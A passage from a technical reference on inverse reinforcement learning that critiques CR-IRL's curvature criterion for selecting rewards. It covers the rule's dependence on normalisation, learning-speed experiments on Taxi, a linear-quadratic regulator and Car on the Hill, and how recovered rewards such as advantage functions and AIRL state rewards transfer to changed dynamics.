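averaged over the state-action pairs that the expert visits. For a small change δ in the parameters, ½·δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Once redundant parameters have been removed so that F is invertible, the criterion can use tr(F⁻¹H) in place of tr(H). A change of parameters turns F into MᵀFM, and the factors of M cancel:

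tr( (MᵀFM)⁻¹ MᵀHM ) = tr( M⁻¹F⁻¹HM ) = tr( F⁻¹H ).

If F is the identity matrix for the original parameters in the table, the weighted traces are −5 for A and −4 for B, both before and after the change.

The weighting also changes how an expert's noise affects the chosen reward. In another example original to this reference, an expert makes two adjustments at once and aims each at zero, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The policy parameters are the two averages, and the observer scales every reward to have unit variance under the expert's policy. All the methods below then return a penalty on the squares of the two adjustments, but with different weights.

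| Method | Penalty on the first square relative to the second |
|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 4 |
| Trace | 16 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 |
| Either rule, weighted by F⁻¹ | 4 |

Under maximum entropy, the expert's greater care over the first adjustment is evidence that it matters more. The trace rule squares the resulting ratio, and the eigenvalue rule cancels it by putting extra weight on the flatter direction. With the Fisher weighting, both rules give the same result as maximum entropy. For Gaussian noise of this kind, the two approaches therefore disagree because of the units in which the criterion measures deviation.

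Metelli's thesis calls parameter distance a poor metric for evaluating results when some parameters don't affect performance. It uses this metric only for the linear-quadratic regulator and otherwise compares policies by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, its criterion for selecting a reward function still relies on distance between parameters.

### The limit on the size of the reward

The criterion needs some limit on the reward's size, but different measures of size favour different rewards. Lazzati and Metelli raise a similar concern about worst-case methods that restrict the feasible set to rewards between −1 and 1. They note that it isn't clear what bias this restriction introduces compared with another bounded set.

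A problem with a single decision makes the bias easy to see. The calculations in the rest of this example are original to this reference. Suppose the expert chooses a number a from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation σ, and the mean is the only policy parameter. Three candidate goals are −|a|, −a² and −a⁴. Each is symmetric with its maximum at zero, so the policy gradient is zero under all three. Writing z for a/σ, the general formula for the Hessian reduces to

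σ² · (curvature) = E[ r(a)·(z² − 1) ].

We can centre each reward so that its average under the expert's policy is zero, and scale it to unit variance. For continuous actions, this is close to CR-IRL's normalisation. CR-IRL limits the length of the vector of rewards at visited state-action pairs, and when actions are continuous, each recorded action appears in that vector once.

The first row of the table gives σ² times the curvature under this normalisation. The other rows instead use rewards scaled so that a deviation of one or three standard deviations lowers the reward by exactly 1.

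| Normalisation | −\|a\| | −a² | −a⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit variance | −1.32 | **−1.41** | −1.22 |
| Cost of 1 at a = σ | −0.80 | −2.00 | **−12.00** |
| Cost of 1 at a = 3σ | **−0.27** | −0.22 | −0.15 |

Each row has a different winner (in bold), although the expert's behaviour is the same in every row. The quartic benefits from the second normalisation because it is very steep beyond one standard deviation, where its cost grows without limit. The third normalisation sets the costs equal further out, which makes the quartic nearly flat over most of the expert's actions.

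Under unit variance, the quadratic has more negative curvature than every other reward, including the two in the table. The curvature is the inner product of the reward with z² − 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is most negative when the reward is a positive multiple of 1 − z². The sharpest reward therefore has this form whatever goal the expert had.

The same reasoning applies in general, because the trace of the Hessian is linear in the reward, with coefficients that depend only on the fitted policy and the recorded trajectories. Once the observer has chosen a norm, those coefficients and the requirement that the Hessian have no positive eigenvalues determine which reward is selected.

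Relying on demonstrations alone is not by itself an objection, since every IRL method has to do so. The problem is that in the example, an observer who fits a Gaussian to the recorded actions, then centres and scales the rewards over them, will get a quadratic from any demonstrations that are symmetric about zero. A soft-optimal expert whose goal is −a⁴ would choose actions with a density proportional to exp(−a⁴/λ), which is flatter in the middle and has thinner tails than a Gaussian. An observer who used the maximum-entropy account and kept the whole distribution could recover the quartic from its logarithm. However, that account would also go wrong if the spread came from a trembling hand, because the noise could then be Gaussian under any of the three goals, and the observer would infer a quadratic.

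The example also depends on treating σ as fixed rather than chosen by the expert. If σ is a policy parameter, the derivative of the return with respect to it is E[r(a)·(z² − 1)]/σ. The first-order condition sets this derivative to zero, so the curvature along the mean is also zero for every remaining candidate. The quadratic can have a peak at the expert's policy only because the policy class fixes σ.

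### Decisions away from the peak

Zero is the best action under all three goals, but their differences matter when zero isn't available. With σ = 1, suppose an agent must choose between a guaranteed deviation of 1.5 and a gamble with an even chance of a deviation of 0 or 2.

Under the quadratic goal, the certain deviation has a penalty of 1.5² = 2.25 and the gamble has an average penalty of (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the agent takes the gamble. Under the quartic goal, the penalties are 5.06 and 8, so it takes the certain deviation. If the expert's true goal is the quartic, an agent trained on the reward with the sharpest peak wrongly takes the gamble, and its expected penalty under the expert's goal is 58% higher than if it had taken the certain deviation. Centring and scaling the rewards doesn't affect either choice.

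The criterion loses the ranking of gambles here, even though they involve actions that the expert took many times. About 13% of the expert's actions lie further than 1.5 from zero, so the demonstrations cover this range well. But the criterion summarises each reward by a single curvature, and rewards with very similar curvatures, such as −1.41 and −1.22, can rank gambles differently. The margin methods had a related weakness, since they could lose the ranking of actions that the expert never took.

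### A reward that teaches well

A defender of the criterion can reply that it was meant to find a reward from which an agent learns the right behaviour quickly, not to identify the true reward. On this view, steepness is desirable because it gives the agent a strong signal when it strays. Metelli's thesis supports this reading, since it describes the aim, intuitively, as finding a reward with good learning properties. The main empirical claim in the abstract of the journal version, by Metelli and colleagues, is also that the recovered reward allows faster learning than the true one.

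If the reward is meant to teach an agent, several of these premises are unnecessary. It doesn't matter whether the expert would have minded small deviations, because the designer wants the agent to avoid them. The expert only has to be good enough to be worth imitating. The dependence on parameters is also easier to defend. An agent that follows the ordinary policy gradient is sensitive to the scale of its parameters, so measuring steepness in those same parameters may suit it well.

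That last defence applies only to some learners. Metelli acknowledges that learning speed depends on the algorithm, and the Car on the Hill experiments used fitted Q-iteration, which doesn't adjust policy parameters. Changing the units in the fitted policy could still change which reward such a learner receives, even though it wouldn't affect how the learner itself works.

The conference paper's stated aim, explaining the expert's motivations, is also broader than teaching an agent well. In the Gaussian example, the quadratic is a good reward for teaching an agent to aim at zero. But whether the expert would accept the gamble depends on the expert's motives. To determine that, an observer needs either evidence of how the expert chooses between deviations or a justified assumption about what causes the deviations.

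## How fast an agent learns from the chosen reward

If the chosen reward is meant to teach, the obvious test is to give it to an untrained agent and count the rounds of training the agent needs. Metelli ran this test in 2017 on three small benchmark tasks. In each one, agents trained on CR-IRL's reward could learn faster than agents trained on the true reward, which defines the task and which the expert had maximised. Metelli calls this result quite unexpected in the conference paper. The reasons are hard to isolate because CR-IRL's reward differs from the true one in several ways at once. It has the form of an advantage function, peaks steeply at the expert's policy, and gives low values to state-action pairs that the expert never visited.

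The literature has no agreed measure of a good reward, so Metelli used several. The main ones were the number of training iterations, the trained agent's return under the true reward, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the expert's.

### Taxi

In the Taxi problem, the agent earns 20 points for a successful drop-off, loses 1 for each time step, and loses a further 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. Metelli computed the optimal policy, fitted the 240-parameter policy class to it and recorded 100 trajectories, both with and without the 10% of random moves.

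New agents then learned from the recovered reward with REINFORCE, starting from completely random behaviour. In each iteration, the algorithm estimated the policy gradient from 100 new trajectories and updated the policy's parameters with the Adam optimiser. Metelli averaged the results over 40 runs. At both noise levels, agents reached a good policy in fewer iterations with the reward chosen by the trace heuristic than with the true reward, as measured by both return and divergence from the expert.

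Metelli also gave CR-IRL's features to two other methods. Maximum entropy IRL produced rewards from which agents learned slowly. When the expert was noiseless, he attributes this to the transition probabilities, which the method needs and he had to estimate from the expert's trajectories. When the expert was noisy, he points out that the method doesn't guarantee a reward for which the expert's policy is at a maximum of the expected return.

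The other method, linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), returns a policy instead of a reward. It was sensitive to noise and to errors in the estimated transitions. Its policies were closer to the expert's than those from behavioural cloning, but they earned less reward. This was because LPAL learned the pick-up and drop-off actions badly, and these actions have the largest rewards.

The ranking changed when Metelli replaced CR-IRL's features with ready-made ones. He used the first 100 proto-value functions, which are smooth functions computed from how the states connect. He removed the part of each that would have given the expert a non-zero policy gradient, then combined the results using each of the three methods. LPAL did best at both noise levels. The trace heuristic was only slightly better than maximum entropy with a noiseless expert, and had no reported advantage over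 it with a noisy one.

Metelli suggests that these features may be unable to express a reward with a sharp peak, and concludes that CR-IRL's feature construction and selection rule depend on each other. This was the only test of the selection rule on features from another source, so the Taxi results support CR-IRL as a whole more than choosing rewards by curvature. A useful control would be a reward picked at random from the compatible ones that put the expert at a maximum. If agents learned just as fast from that reward, ruling out minima and saddle points would explain the gain without the preference for steepness.

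### A controller with one parameter

The second task is a one-dimensional linear-quadratic regulator. An agent at position s on a line applies a push a, and some random noise moves it further:

s′ = s + a + noise, with reward −0.9·s² − 0.9·a².

The expert's push is k times the current state s, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The best value of k is about −0.615, so each push removes roughly 60% of the distance to zero. Metelli recorded 20 trajectories of 100 steps, all starting at −4, and used REINFORCE with Adam to train agents that started with k = −0.2.

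The experiment compared five rewards: the true reward, CR-IRL's reward, the expert's advantage function, and two rewards from gradient IRL, one built from squares of s and a and the other from their absolute values. With a consistent expert (σ² = 0.01), CR-IRL's reward brought k closer to the expert's value, and faster, than any of the others.

With a very noisy expert (σ² = 1), agents trained on CR-IRL's reward settled on a k well away from the best value. Metelli notes that the agents' return didn't suffer, because k matters less when the noise is large. The task's coefficients confirm this: an error of 0.1 in k lowers the return by about 2.3 points, while the expert itself loses about 180. The error would matter more to someone using the reward to infer how strongly the expert meant to push.

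### Car on the Hill

In the third task, the car must reach the top of the hill without going too fast or leaving the track on the other side. The true reward is +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 at every other step. Here the expert did not belong to the policy class fitted to its behaviour. Metelli trained it by fitted Q-iteration with decision trees, then fitted a Gaussian policy to 20 of its trajectories. A random action replaced the expert's choice 0%, 10% or 20% of the time.

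At all three noise levels, fitted Q-iteration found a good policy in fewer iterations with CR-IRL's reward than with the true reward. Metelli notes that the recovered rewards look uninformative at first glance and differ considerably from the true reward.

With a noiseless expert, a single iteration was enough, which helps to explain the speed. Fitted Q-iteration normally starts with Q-values of zero, so after one iteration its estimates contain only the immediate reward. Each further iteration adds the reward from one more step ahead. Under the true reward, the car's estimates therefore don't favour any action at the start until there have been about as many iterations as there are steps to the top. If an agent succeeds after one iteration, its reward must already separate right actions from wrong ones at each step. Advantage functions do this, as does a reward that simply penalises actions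 the expert didn't take.

### The comparison with behavioural cloning

The thesis also claims that agents trained on the recovered reward outperform behavioural cloning. On Car on the Hill, cloning matched a noiseless expert but got worse as the expert became noisier. With a noisy expert, the cloned policy still reached the top almost every time but took longer than necessary, whereas agents trained on CR-IRL's reward took close to the minimum number of steps.

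The Taxi comparison was more controversial. CR-IRL's policy class included a term for random moves, set to the expert's actual noise level. In the thesis, the cloned policy had no such term, so it was fitted to the random moves as if they were choices. One reviewer of Metelli's conference paper called this "an extremely unfair advantage" that could account for CR-IRL's whole lead over cloning, and asked what would happen if cloning used the same model.

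The Taxi plot in the published version includes behavioural cloning fitted both with and without the noise term, and Metelli still describes cloning as very susceptible to noise. Using the wrong policy model therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

However, a policy that reproduces a noisy expert also reproduces its random moves. In Taxi, a third of these are pick-ups or drop-offs, nearly all of them illegal, so the penalties alone lower the score by about 0.33 points per step. The agents trained on the recovered reward used a policy without the noise term, so they could learn to avoid these mistakes. A stricter comparison would remove the noise term from the cloned policy before running it. Both methods would then be given the noise level and neither would have to reproduce the noise, so any advantage of CR-IRL would have to come from the reward.

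The abstract of the 2020 journal version, by Metelli and colleagues, no longer mentions beating behavioural cloning.

### Steepness, scale and shaping

For the one-dimensional controller, Metelli reports the estimated gradient and curvature at the expert's policy. The last column below, which is not in the thesis, gives the size of the curvature divided by the uncertainty of the gradient.

| Expert's noise | Reward | Curvature | Uncertainty of the gradient | Curvature relative to uncertainty |
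|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ² = 0.01 | True reward | −6.4 ± 5.8 | ± 0.09 | 72 |
| σ² = 0.01 | Advantage function | −223 ± 114 | ± 1.5 | 152 |
| σ² = 0.01 | CR-IRL | −28,702 ± 2,586 | ± 55 | 518 |
| σ² = 1 | True reward | −3.1 ± 7.3 | ± 0.5 | 6 |
| σ² = 1 | Advantage function | −3.6 ± 6.5 | ± 0.5 | 7 |
| σ² = 1 | CR-IRL | −1,854 ± 148 | ± 11 | 172 |

With a consistent expert, the curvature under CR-IRL's reward is about 4,500 times that under the true reward. This difference alone does not explain faster learning, because multiplying a reward by 4,500 would increase the curvature by the same factor but hardly affect the agents in this experiment. Their optimizer, Adam, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. A larger reward increases the gradients and the divisor together, so the step stays almost the same.

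The first two rows show that scale does affect these figures. The advantage function is a shaped version of the true reward. Shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy that starts from the same state, so it cannot change the curvature. Calculated from the task's coefficients, the exact curvature at σ² = 0.01 is about −125 for both rewards, apart from a very small effect of stopping after 100 steps. The estimates of −6.4 and −223 therefore can't both refer to the rewards in their original units.

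Rescaling would account for the difference. The expert's largest expected penalty under the true reward is about 19.8, at the first step, and dividing −125 by 19.8 gives −6.3, very close to the reported value. The advantage function is much smaller:

A(s, a) = −2.34·((a − k·s)² − σ²).

With σ = 0.1, even a push three standard deviations away from the expert's average has an advantage of only −0.19. Scaling this function up to the size of the true reward would multiply its curvature by a factor of dozens. With σ = 1, the same formula gives −18.7, so the two rewards are already similar in size, and their reported curvatures are similar too.

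The last column avoids this problem, because rescaling a reward changes the curvature and the gradient's uncertainty by the same factor. If an agent follows gradient estimates and its k is off by a small amount δ, the gradient is roughly the curvature times δ, so multiplying the column by δ gives the gradient's size relative to its uncertainty. At σ² = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in k gives a gradient about five times its uncertainty under CR-IRL's reward, 1.5 times under the advantage function and 0.7 times under the true reward.

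By this measure, CR-IRL's lead over the true reward shrinks from a factor of 4,500 to about 7. The comparison is rough, since the curvature under the true reward is very uncertain and CR-IRL's uncertainty may partly reflect differences between the rewards it recovered in separate runs. Still, a clearer gradient signal is a plausible reason for the faster learning at σ² = 0.01. But more curvature doesn't always help, as the trace rule's results in the two-dimensional version of the task showed.

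Shaping can't be the whole explanation either. In the one-dimensional task, the advantage function was one of the five rewards, and agents learned faster from CR-IRL's reward. For Taxi, Metelli also built a second set of features by using estimated transition probabilities to convert Q-values into rewards rather than advantages. CR-IRL performed about equally well with either set.

The Taxi result is weaker evidence than it seems. Shaped versions of a reward all have the same curvature, so under a limit on size the trace rule selects the one with the smallest values at visited pairs. It may therefore select something similar to an advantage function even when the features don't have that form.

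### Low rewards away from the demonstrations

An agent that explores also needs rewards for state-action pairs that the expert never visited. In the one-dimensional task, Metelli interpolated them from the nearest recorded pairs and then mixed in a measure of closeness to the demonstrations:

final reward = 0.5·(recovered reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + 0.5·(closeness to the recorded pairs).

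Closeness declines gradually with distance. A state-action pair at distance 4 from a single recorded pair gets 61% of the value of one right next to it, and a pair at distance 8 gets 14%. Because states and actions are continuous here, an agent will almost never repeat a recorded pair exactly. Half the weight in its reward therefore depends only on how close it stays to what the expert did.

Metelli trained agents with and without the closeness term to test its effect. Learning was slow and varied a lot between runs when the term was left out. Adding it moved k towards the best value faster, and the benefit was larger for the consistent expert, whose trajectories cover less of the state space.

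Metelli also varied how many neighbours he averaged over. Without the closeness term, one neighbour worked best for the noisy expert and 50 for the consistent one, but with the term, the number had little effect. He explains that the interpolated reward is unreliable far from the data. The result also suggests that much of the guidance came from the closeness term, since agents learned about equally well from quite different interpolations of the recovered reward.

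The same term probably helped when demonstrations were scarce. With 2 to 20 trajectories, CR-IRL was less sensitive to their number than gradient IRL was. Metelli attributes this to the penalty on regions the expert hadn't visited.

Such a penalty can speed up learning without any comparison of curvatures. If the expert in the three-state line always goes right, and an observer gives every recorded move a reward of 0 and every other move −1, an agent learns to go right from its immediate rewards alone, faster than it would from a single reward at the right-hand end. Assigning rewards this way would work for any consistent expert whose demonstrations cover every state, whatever its goal. Fast learning in the expert's own environment is therefore weak evidence that a method has chosen well among the feasible rewards.

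Metelli reports no Taxi run without the rule that gave unvisited state-action pairs the lowest reward among the visited ones. With a noiseless expert, most of the contrast between right and wrong actions must have come from this rule. The noisy expert's data are more informative about the recovered reward itself, because they include some wrong actions. The agent also learned faster from CR-IRL's reward than from the true one with the noisy expert, so the penalty on unvisited pairs is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

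Two further runs on the one-dimensional task would help separate the effects. One would train agents on closeness alone, and the other on the sum of the true reward and closeness. If agents in either run learned as fast as they did with CR-IRL, the curvature criterion would have contributed little to the speed.

### Rewards designed for fast learning

Other researchers have studied which rewards help an agent learn quickly, without trying to recover an expert's goal. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes this as a teacher replacing the original reward, which is often zero at most steps, with one that makes the task easier to learn. The teacher already knows the target behaviour, so it can legitimately choose a reward by how fast the agent learns from it.

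*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) reports an experiment on how the choice of reward affects learning speed in a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. The researchers drew about 10 million random rewards and found 5,000 that made a given target policy optimal. For each of the 5,000, they ran 10,000 steps of Q-learning, which updates a stored Q-value for each state-action pair from experience. The number of steps at which the learner preferred the correct action varied widely between rewards, although every reward would eventually have led to the same policy.

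One predictor of learning speed was the range of discount factors over which a reward works. Sowerby and colleagues define a reward's subjective discount as the lowest discount factor an agent can use if the target policy must stay optimal at that value and at every value between it and the environment's own. A low subjective discount means the agent needs little foresight. On the three-state line, the reward (0.8, 0, 1) requires a discount factor of at least 0.8, while (−1, −0.5, 0) works for any value above zero. Rewards with a low subjective discount generally led to faster learning on the grid, although intermediate values gave the best results in a further test.

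Their other criterion is the action gap, the difference in Q-value between the best action and the second best. A linear program finds rewards between −1 and 1 that make the smallest gap in any state as large as possible, both at the environment's discount factor and at a lower one. This is a margin method like Ng and Russell's, except that theirs maximises the sum of the gaps over all states. On the grid, the program's reward led to 88,364 correct preferences in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the original reward.

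Scale complicates these comparisons too. In a corridor of 60 states with γ = 0.95, Sowerby and colleagues compared a reward of +1 at the goal with a penalty of −1 for every step before it. The action gaps were 0.0024 and 0.0485, and the penalty led to much faster learning. But with n steps left to the goal, the values under the two rewards are γⁿ and −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so

V(penalty) = 20·(V(goal) − 1).

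The same relation holds for the Q-values. The penalty's gap and its range of Q-values are both 20 times as large, so the gaps are identical relative to the range.

The difference in speed must therefore have another cause, which Sowerby and colleagues explain by citing a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons. Q-learning started with all its values at zero. Under the goal reward, an agent has nothing to guide it until it reaches the goal by chance, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Under the penalty, zero is an optimistic estimate, so every action the agent has tried looks worse than those it hasn't, and it explores systematically. By the formula, starting at zero under the penalty is equivalent to starting at 1, the highest possible value, under the goal reward.

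Other tests in the same corridor do suggest that the gap matters. When every state had its own reward, the agent learned quickly from the reward the program chose. It did much worse with a reward whose gap was close to zero, even though that reward also gave feedback in every state. The agent learned more slowly when subgoals were rewarded at a constant rate than when there were no subgoals, but rewards that rose towards the goal sped learning up. These results come from Q-learning on small problems, with only preliminary checks on another algorithm.

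In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) changed the learning rule and left the reward alone, so a change in reward scale can't explain their results. They wanted larger gaps because estimated Q-values contain errors. If the best action leads by only a small amount ε, an error of that size can make the agent prefer the wrong one. In their example, an agent can repeatedly eat cake, which gives an immediate reward but risks a permanently bad state. Abstaining is better by only ε, because the usual Q-value assumes that the agent eats once and abstains from then on. An agent misled by a small error would instead eat the cake every time.

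One of their rules, called advantage learning, subtracts a fraction α of the current gap from each inferior action's value at every update:

new Q(s, a) = usual update − α·(V(s) − Q(s, a)), with 0 ≤ α < 1,

where V(s) is the highest current Q-value in state s. With exact Q-values, the rule still leads to an optimal policy. On 60 Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues found that it scored significantly higher than the standard rule in 37 and significantly lower in one. Across the games, the median improvement was 8.4%. They suggest that larger gaps may also reduce the tendency of such learners to overestimate values.

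This mechanism could contribute to CR-IRL's results on Car on the Hill, where the learner also chooses actions by comparing estimated Q-values. Such a contribution would not be evidence for the curvature criterion itself, which sets no minimum gap in any single state. The low reward for unvisited pairs affects the gap more directly, by lowering the value of actions the expert didn't take.

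## What the chosen reward makes an agent do in a changed environment

People usually recover a reward, instead of copying the expert's policy, so that they can reuse it where the copied policy would fail. Metelli's conference paper says that IRL allows this in any environment where the reward's features are well defined. It also recommends the advantage function as a form for the reward, because it encodes "more local and more transferable information" than the Q-function. The experiments don't test transfer, since every agent learned in the environment where the expert had acted.

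One reviewer of Metelli's paper suspected that features rich enough to make the policy gradient zero would overfit the demonstrations, and expected problems if the dynamics or the available actions changed. The reviewer asked, "What am I missing that allows this approach to get beyond behavioral cloning?" If the reward is an optimal expert's advantage function, a short proof shows that the approach never gets beyond cloning, however the dynamics change.

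### A reward that repeats the expert under any dynamics

Suppose the expert is optimal, and use its advantage function A as the reward in a new environment with the same states and actions. The transition probabilities, the discount factor γ′ and the starting state can all be different. Whatever the agent does there, its return is

E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γ′ A(s₁, a₁) + γ′² A(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ 0,

because an optimal expert's advantages are never positive. If the agent copies the expert in every state, each term is 0, which is the highest possible return. The expert's policy is therefore optimal in the new environment too. If every other action has a strictly negative advantage, it is the only policy that is optimal from every state.

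An agent trained on this reward learns the policy that behavioural cloning would have copied directly. The proof uses only the signs of the advantages, so it also covers any reward that is 0 for the expert's actions and negative for all other actions. CR-IRL returns such a reward when the fitted policy is deterministic and unvisited state-action pairs get a negative reward.

The sizes of the advantages matter in the reviewer's other case, where the set of available actions changes. If the agent can no longer take the expert's action, a true advantage function ranks the remaining actions by how much return each would have lost in the old environment. A cloned policy doesn't provide this ranking. CR-IRL can't provide it either for actions the expert never took if they all receive the same penalty, as they did in the Taxi experiments.

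### Reversing the controls

On the three-state line, the expert always goes right. Under the state reward (0, 0, 1), going left has an advantage of −0.81, −1.71 or −0.90 in states 1, 2 and 3. If someone reverses the controls, so that the action "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right, an agent trained with these advantages as its reward still chooses "right" everywhere. It ends up in state 1 and stays there without penalty under its own reward. If it starts in state 1, it earns 0 under the state reward, when it could have earned 8.1. An agent trained on the state reward learns to choose "left" and reaches state 3.

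The table compares five rewards, all calculated from (0, 0, 1) and the original transitions. Each makes the expert's policy optimal on the original line.

| Reward | Choices under reversed controls | Where the agent ends up |
|---|---|---|
| State reward (0, 0, 1) | "left" everywhere | State 3 |
| Advantage function A(s, a) | "right" everywhere | State 1 |
| Q-function Q(s, a) | "left" everywhere | State 3 |
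| r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), using the actual next state s′ | "left" everywhere | State 3 |
| Shaped so that "left" always earns 0 | "left" in state 1, "right" in states 2 and 3 | Back and forth between states 1 and 2 |

The third row goes against Metelli's comparison. The Q-function includes V(s), which is highest in state 3, so it indicates which states are valuable. Subtracting V(s) removes that information. Q-functions are still not good rewards in general, because they reward an agent for staying in valuable states. Suppose leaving a state earns 10 once and waiting earns nothing. At γ = 0.9 the Q-values are 10 for leaving and 9 for waiting, so an agent rewarded with its Q-values would wait forever, for a discounted total of 90.

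The fourth row is also an advantage function, but it uses the state the agent actually reaches instead of the state the action used to lead to. Shaping of this kind is harmless under any dynamics. The second row causes trouble because its reward for each action has the old transitions built into it.

The two versions are indistinguishable on the original line. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the difference between them S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for particular next states but not the expected reward for each action. The paper shows that the behaviour of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann expert determines the reward only up to S′-redistribution and potential-based shaping. More demonstrations from such an expert on the original line could therefore rule out the Q-function, but they can't separate the other four rewards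 unless the observer restricts the form of the reward. The paper also defines distances between rewards that bound how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong one, but these distances apply to one set of transitions and one discount factor. The rewards in the first two rows are zero distance apart on the original line, but they lead an agent to opposite ends once the controls are reversed.

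The last row shows that other ways of fixing the shaping term have their own consequences. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) make the choice explicit by fixing the average reward in each state under an "anchor" policy. The advantage function averages 0 in each state under the expert's policy, and the reward in the last row averages 0 under a policy that always goes left. Hao and colleagues note that the reward to transfer is defined only once someone has chosen such a normalisation.

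They then study how to estimate the chosen reward's Q-function in the new environment. Solving the equations for both environments together, instead of estimating the reward first and then planning, removes the first-order effect of one source of error from the original environment. A test in a sepsis simulator supported the theory. But better estimation can't correct a normalisation that misrepresents what the expert wanted.

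### Noisy experts and restricted policy classes

The result carries over exactly to a soft-optimal expert. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao and colleagues prove that any function of the state can serve as the expert's value function. Setting it to zero gives the reward λ·log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy and λ the temperature. An agent with the same bonus for randomness then maximises

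E[ Σ γᵗ·λ·( log π_E(aₜ|sₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ].

Each term, averaged over the agent's actions in a state, is −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the expert's. This average is never positive and equals zero only when the two policies match, so the agent reproduces the expert's noisy policy under any dynamics. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum entropy methods implicitly treat the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the expert is myopic.

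An agent without the bonus gets a reward close to 0 in states where the expert nearly always took the same action, and a lower reward where the expert's actions varied. It loses at least 0.69λ each time it visits a state where the expert chose evenly between two actions, compared with 0.01λ where the expert took one action 99% of the time. The agent will therefore avoid states where the expert was inconsistent, whatever the expert's goal was.

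With a restricted policy class, only part of the result holds. Any policy's advantages average to zero in every state under that policy, whether or not it is optimal, and CR-IRL's second phase gives its reward features the same property. The fitted policy therefore has a value of zero in every state of any environment, and its Q-function there is the reward. This means the policy gradient in the new environment sums the same contribution from each state as before, weighted by how often the agent now visits that state. The gradient remains zero if every state's contribution is zero, but if the contributions only cancelled across states, they no longer cancel under the new visit frequencies.

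For example, the curvature criterion selected the reward (0, 1, 0.67) for the expert who goes right nine times out of ten in every state. Going right is better than going left by 0.71 in state 1 and 0.47 in state 2, but worse by 0.24 in state 3. Starting from state 1, the discounted visits to the three states are 1.3, 1.7 and 7.1, and the gradient is zero. Under reversed controls, the visits become 9.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the gradient rises to 6.8. An agent that starts from the expert's policy and follows the gradient will choose "right" even more often, which keeps it in state 1, the only state with no reward.

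### A corridor with an exit

Rewards on states avoid the problem with reversed controls. Reversal only renames the actions, so any state reward that led an agent to the right before still does. Other changes, such as the wall between states 2 and 3, can make state rewards that fit the same original behaviour lead to different behaviour.

With different L1 penalties, Ng and Russell's linear program returned (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which describe the same agent on the original line. Suppose someone extends the line into a long corridor and gives every new state the same reward as the other non-goal states. Each state also has an exit, which ends the episode at once and is worth 0. With −1 in the non-goal states, walking to a goal n steps away is worth

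−(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) + 10·0.9ⁿ = −10 + 20·0.9ⁿ.

With a reward of −1 in the non-goal states, walking to the goal is worth 0.63 from six steps away and −0.43 from seven, so the agent takes the exit whenever the goal is seven or more steps away. With a reward of 0 in those states, walking from n steps away is worth 10·0.9ⁿ, which is always positive, so the agent never takes the exit.

The first reward is twice the second, minus 1. When every policy runs forever, a constant does not change how the policies rank, because it adds the same amount to each policy's return. Once there is an exit, subtracting 1 penalises the agent for each step it stays.

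Either agent may be wrong about the expert. If the expert did not mind the non-goal states, the agent that leaves at seven steps gives up a return of 4.8. If the expert disliked them as much as it liked the goal, the agent that walks 20 steps gets −7.6 instead of 0. The demonstrations on the original line contain no evidence either way, because the expert never had an exit.

### Learning a reward on states alone

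Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) was an early attempt to keep the old dynamics out of the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to tell the expert's steps from an agent's, while the agent learns to imitate the expert well enough to fool it. In the simple version, the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert is

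exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) ).

Once the agent matches the expert, f equals log π_E, which is the soft-optimal expert's advantage function. Fu and colleagues call this reward heavily "entangled" with the training environment, and warn that it may only encourage mimicry. They therefore replace f with

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

and keep only g as the reward. The function h can absorb the shaping. If the transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward up to a constant.

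"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that a recovered state reward will work under all dynamics if the training environment satisfies a "decomposability" condition. The condition is that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The line meets this condition because state 1 can lead to 1 or 2, which links 1 and 2, and state 2 can lead to 1 or 3, which links 1 and 3.

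The theorem also requires a noisy expert, whose choices reveal the differences between Q-values. Suppose a soft-optimal expert on the line goes right with odds of 4 to 1 in states 1 and 3, and 16 to 1 in state 2. At γ = 0.9, only the state reward (0, 0.19, 1) fits, up to scale and a constant. If the expert always goes right, every reward in the feasible set still fits.

Links between states aren't enough when transitions are random. If every action leads to the same distribution over next states, all the states may be linked, but the expert's preferences among them can't be inferred from its choices. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the condition in terms of matrix rank instead. For state rewards, one can test this by computing the difference in next-state probabilities between each pair of actions in a state. If the matrix of these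 differences has rank one less than the number of states, the reward is determined up to a constant shift.

Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to work under all dynamics. The next-state version of the advantage function is a counterexample.

Experiments with AIRL show that entangled rewards transfer poorly to changed environments. In random environments with 16 states, AIRL with a state reward recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on it under new transitions acted optimally. With a state-action reward, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage function, and the agent did only slightly better than one acting at random. In a small maze whose wall moved between training and testing, only AIRL with a state reward consistently reached the goal. The other IRL methods learned rewards for taking the old path, which the wall now blocked.

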